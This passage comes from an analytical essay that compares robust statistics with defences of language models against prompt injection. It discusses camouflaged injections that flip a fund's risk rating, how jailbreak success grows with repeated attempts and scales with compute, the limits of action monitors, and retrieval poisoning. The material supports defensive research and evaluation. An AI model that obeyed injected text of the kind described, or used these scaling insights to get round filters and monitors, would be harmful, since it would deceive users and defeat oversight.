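Those mistakes may almost never occur in practice. For any fixed distribution of outputs and any error rate above zero, some filter blocks all forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted text less often than that rate. If the model's outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, though no general method can construct one for every length. Robust statistics, by contrast, gives a minimum error for each contamination fraction.

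In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced this in June 2026 as a mathematical proof. The proof supports a narrower conclusion, that a checker can't prove certain true statements about how long a program must be to output a given prompt. A filter can block the prompt without proving any of these statements. The theorem also doesn't require the system to remain useful, and a system that refuses every prompt would stop all the adversarial ones. NIST's advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating defenses is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the proof.

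Amer and colleagues show that controlling actions can be easier than judging text. If a monitor sees every action a program attempts and can stop any of them, it can perfectly enforce a ban on a fixed list of actions. Such a ban suits actions that are always forbidden, such as deleting a database. But sending an email or paying an invoice is harmful only if the user didn't authorize it, and a monitor that can't check the authorization is, like the agent, unable to distinguish the harmful case from the harmless one.

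## Where does the comparison with robust statistics fail?

The comparison fails most clearly on two points. First, a forged sentence that reads like ordinary text can do as much harm as a conspicuous one, whereas measurement errors that blend in with accurate readings can barely move an average. Second, an attacker who fails can often try again, whereas efficiency describes an estimator's typical error on a single sample. Some other differences are smaller than they look. For example, statisticians' models already allow for an attacker who has studied the defense.

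### Harm without an outlier

In a mean, the further a reading is from the rest, the more it moves the result and the easier it is to spot. This is why resilience limits the harm that hidden readings can do. In text, an injection can do harm without being conspicuous. Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, studied injections written to match the professional language of the document around them. A crude injection is a command to the model to ignore its instructions. One camouflaged injection was a claim, added to a report on an investment fund, that the fund's "medium-high" risk rating was too cautious and that the real risk was low. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then classified the fund as low-risk. In Pai's earlier tests, the filter Llama Guard 3 had caught crude injections but none of the camouflaged ones.

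| Model | Crude injection succeeds | Camouflaged injection succeeds | Camouflaged, after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 14.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1% | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.9% | 21.1% | 3.3% |

(Each figure comes from 90 trials. In the last column, Claude Haiku first rewrites the document in neutral language, whichever model the agent uses.)

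Only Gemini followed the conspicuous injections more often than the hidden ones. Successful attacks were also hard to recognise afterwards, because in 91 of 141 the agent's answer had the same form as a legitimate conclusion. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* describes a public competition in which an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts, and at least once against each of the 13 models.

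Harm might still grow with some other measure. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) proposes influence, arguing that an attacker who controls only a few passages can change the answer only if those passages have an unusually large effect on it, and that this effect leaves traces in the model's attention. In *When Context Bites*, Ren (2026) found that a check for uncertainty failed because models often gave poisoned answers with more confidence than unpoisoned ones. But the models' attention concentrated on the poisoned documents, and a detector based on this could flag an attack even when the answer stayed the same.

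This is a serious reply, but a passage can have strong influence without being forged. If only one of ten passages answers the question, a good model has to rely on it, whoever wrote it. Influence also doesn't measure the harm a change does, since the same shift of attention could alter the name of a mountain or the account number on an invoice. *Through the Stealth Lens* leaves open whether an attacker could make the traces too hard to compute, as Ball and colleagues' time-lock puzzles do for fast prompt filters.

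No measure can work in every case. A forged approval that looks exactly like a genuine one gets the same score on any measure, even though acting on the forgery may lose the whole payment.

### When honest sources say different things

The ten sleep readings differ, but they all measure the effect of the same drugs, so each can be checked against the others. Ten documents about a company may cover ten different matters. If one reports a fraud and the others don't mention it, that report is an outlier but may still be true.

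Agreement among retrieved passages can even be a sign of poisoning. The detector in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) looks for influential words that recur across passages, because an attacker who plants several passages usually repeats the same false answer in each.

Statisticians meet a similar problem in regression. Suppose nine patients receive no drug and one receives a dose. The estimated effect of the drug depends on the gap between that patient and the others. If someone adds λ hours to that patient's recorded outcome, the data look the same as if the drug's effect were λ hours larger, so any equivariant regression estimator must raise its estimate by λ. Because λ can be any size, one false record in ten can make the estimate wrong by any amount.

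So the comparison with a simple average fails, but robust statistics can still describe sources that each cover something different. The theory doesn't solve the problem, though, because data from nine untreated patients contain no information about what the drug does.

Many texts do overlap, however. Several newspapers may report the same event, which helps explain why RobustRAG lost little accuracy on short news questions. A single document can also support a fact in more than one place. In Pai's example, the attacker contradicted the fund's rating but left the evidence for it in the document. After paraphrasing, Gemini rated the fund medium-high again and cited its concentrated positions and exposure to geopolitical risk.

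### How success grows with repeated attempts

Variance averages over many samples, so a rare large error may hardly affect it. For an attacker, one success may be enough. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attack has a 2.9% chance of success, roughly the rate for indirect attacks against GPT-6 Sol in OpenAI's tests, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 95%. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. They warn that this calculation may not hold when attackers adapt or requests differ in difficulty.

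Measured success grows more slowly. The first two rows below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others from tests Anthropic published in September 2026.

| Model | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
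| Claude Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 27 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 7 of 40 scenarios |

(The Opus 5 figures include requests that a safety classifier passed to an older model.)

The formula overestimates the success rate of repeated attempts because attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. In an extreme case, an attack might always work in one scenario out of 40 and never in the rest. Its success rate per attempt would be 2.5%, and after any number of attempts it would still have succeeded in only 2.5% of the scenarios.

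Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences by giving each harmful request its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. For large N, the share of requests that withstand N attempts is then about

[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function. A small α means that many requests almost never succeed. If α is 0.4, ten times as many attempts reduce the share that holds out to 40% of its previous value. A model that refused 20% of requests through 100 attempts would refuse about 8% through 1,000.

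Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that which attack works better can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the prompt succeeded less often than a more sophisticated attack on the first try, but more often by the 15th.

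Researchers disagree about what happens after many more attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the share of requests that hold out falls as a power of the number of attempts k when there is no injected attack text. With a strong injection it falls roughly as

k^(−ν) × e^(−μk),

where ν and μ are positive constants. The exponential factor appears when even the safest requests keep some minimum chance of failure. Under attack, a weaker model showed this faster decline, while a stronger one still followed the power law.

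Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, thinks the exponential decline may come from small test sets. In a test with 400 requests, the attacker eventually succeeds on all but the hardest one. If each attempt on that request has a fixed success probability p, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which declines exponentially whatever the pattern across requests in general. Biroli also found that the power-law exponent was not constant but rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred.

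Biroli's statistical model, fitted to at most 100 variations of each prompt, predicted the share of prompts on which the attack would still fail after up to 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2. Feng and colleagues' formula was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9 on the same two language models. These language models had only 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the attack made random changes without using the results of failed attempts, so the result may not carry over to a skilled attacker.

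Improving the attacker can matter more than giving it extra attempts. Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. The success rate per attempt against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. Anthropic's probes, which check the output of tools for injected instructions, lowered the rate to 18.21%, but within 200 attempts the attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because the attacker trained on the scenarios it later attacked.

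For the same reason, a long run of failed attacks is limited evidence of safety. If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.05%, but only for attacks of the kind people tried. Willison (2026) notes that someone with a more sophisticated method might still get past the email assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts.

### What retrying costs the attacker

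Anthropic notes that repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and defenders notice each failure with probability d and then lock the attacker out. His chance of ever succeeding is

p/[p + d(1 − p)].

If p is 2.9% and d is 10%, this is 23%, even if he would otherwise keep trying forever. The calculation assumes that he can't return with a new account.

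An attacker can also make many attempts at once by sending one email to a thousand inboxes. If the success rate is 0.1%, he compromises one inbox on average, whether or not the attempts are correlated. If they are independent, there is a 37% chance that he compromises none. If every agent reacts identically, there is a 99.9% chance that he compromises none and a 0.1% chance that he compromises all thousand. The average success rate is enough to estimate how many inboxes he compromises over many such campaigns, but not how likely a single campaign is to compromise a large number of them.

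Attempts also differ in how much computation they take. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, counted the computing operations an attacker uses before succeeding on half of a set of harmful requests. One attack, which uses the model's internal gradients to search for an effective string of characters, needed about 20 trillion operations against a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 400 trillion against one with 7 billion. Ready-made prompt templates needed only 8 trillion and 23 trillion. Attacking the larger model therefore takes 20 times as much computation with the first method, but less than three times as much with the templates, which an attacker would probably choose because they need fewer operations.

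The attack that succeeds most often in a fixed number of attempts may not be the one that needs the least computation. Against one version of the model Tulu 3, an attacker model that rewrote its prompts succeeded on 75% of requests within ten attempts, and templates succeeded on 67%, but the rewriting attack needed about twice as much computation to reach 50%. More safety training did not always increase the computation an attack needed. Templates needed 52 trillion operations after Tulu 3's first stage of training, on example answers, and 26 trillion after its last stage. None of these amounts would deter a determined attacker. The gradient search took one to three minutes per request on one graphics card.

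Retries affect measured success rates but not worst-case guarantees. Xiang and colleagues certify an answer only if no planted passage could make it wrong, so an attacker gains nothing by trying a thousand passages one at a time. But the certificate assumes that no more than one of the ten passages is false at once. If failed passages stay in the collection, later attempts add to them and could break that assumption.

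### Efficiency without a known best

No unbiased estimator of the mean from n normal readings can have a variance below σ²/n, so statisticians can measure efficiency against that bound. Nobody knows the best achievable score for an agent that handles email, so evaluations compare a defended model with the same model undefended.

In robust statistics, efficiency can't exceed 1 because it compares an estimator with the best one possible. An undefended model can be far from the best, so a defended model can complete more tasks than the original, as Llama 3.3 did after Meta-SecAlign training. In Pai's trials, paraphrasing raised the share of tasks that Llama 3.1 completed from 75.0% to 87.2%. Those trials all included attacks, so they don't measure the premium, which is the performance a defense loses when there is no attack. Much of the gain came from fewer refusals. Llama refused 39 of the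 180 tasks without a defense and none with paraphrasing.

The size of the loss also changes as models improve. Multi-CaMeL, for example, caused a smaller loss on average for stronger models. The tests change too. Anthropic stopped reporting results on Gray Swan's benchmark for some older models that recent competitions had targeted, which allowed it to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, so scores from earlier reports are not directly comparable with new ones.

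Even the definition of a successful attack is unsettled. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases when they counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but in 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. They reviewed 50 answers from the chatbot Vicuna, and 31 merely translated the request back into English. The two automatic judges in Biroli's experiments also disagreed. People found real harm in 14% of the answers one judge had flagged and in 79% of those the other had flagged.

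Statisticians' reference point depends on the error distribution they assume, since an estimator that is fully efficient for normal errors can lose efficiency when the errors have longer tails. Anscombe's premium does not require a best possible rule, because it only compares results with and without the defense on the same clean data. It can be used for text if the tasks and the judge stay fixed.

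The maximum score on a benchmark also limits how much performance a defense can have lost there. Qwen3.6 completed 87.6% of AgentDojo's tasks after Meta-SecAlign training, so even an ideal system could score at most 12.4 percentage points higher. This limit doesn't apply to tasks outside the benchmark.

### The attacker's knowledge and the attacker's share

Like designers of text defenses, statisticians plan for opponents who study their methods, not only for accidents. Huber's opponent knows the estimator, and an adaptive adversary also sees the sample before choosing which readings to corrupt. These assumptions are harsher than real conditions usually are because, as Anthropic points out, attackers typically don't know the details of the system they are attacking.

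Those theorems do assume a fixed contamination fraction ε. An assistant that searches the open web can't know this fraction, because someone who can publish one false page can often publish ten. If the system reads ten passages separately and takes a vote, five planted passages are enough to prevent a genuine majority. But planting more is riskier for the attacker. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* reports that attacks with few forged documents are harder to detect but succeed less often, so the most effective attacks are the easiest for its method to catch.

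Some systems naturally limit how much of their input an attacker can falsify. If a company's staff approve every document in a collection, an outsider may have to deceive or bribe someone for each false page. An assistant that reads only signed messages from ten colleagues faces at most one dishonest source in ten if nine of the colleagues are honest and their accounts are secure. No such count of honest sources exists for a search of the open web.
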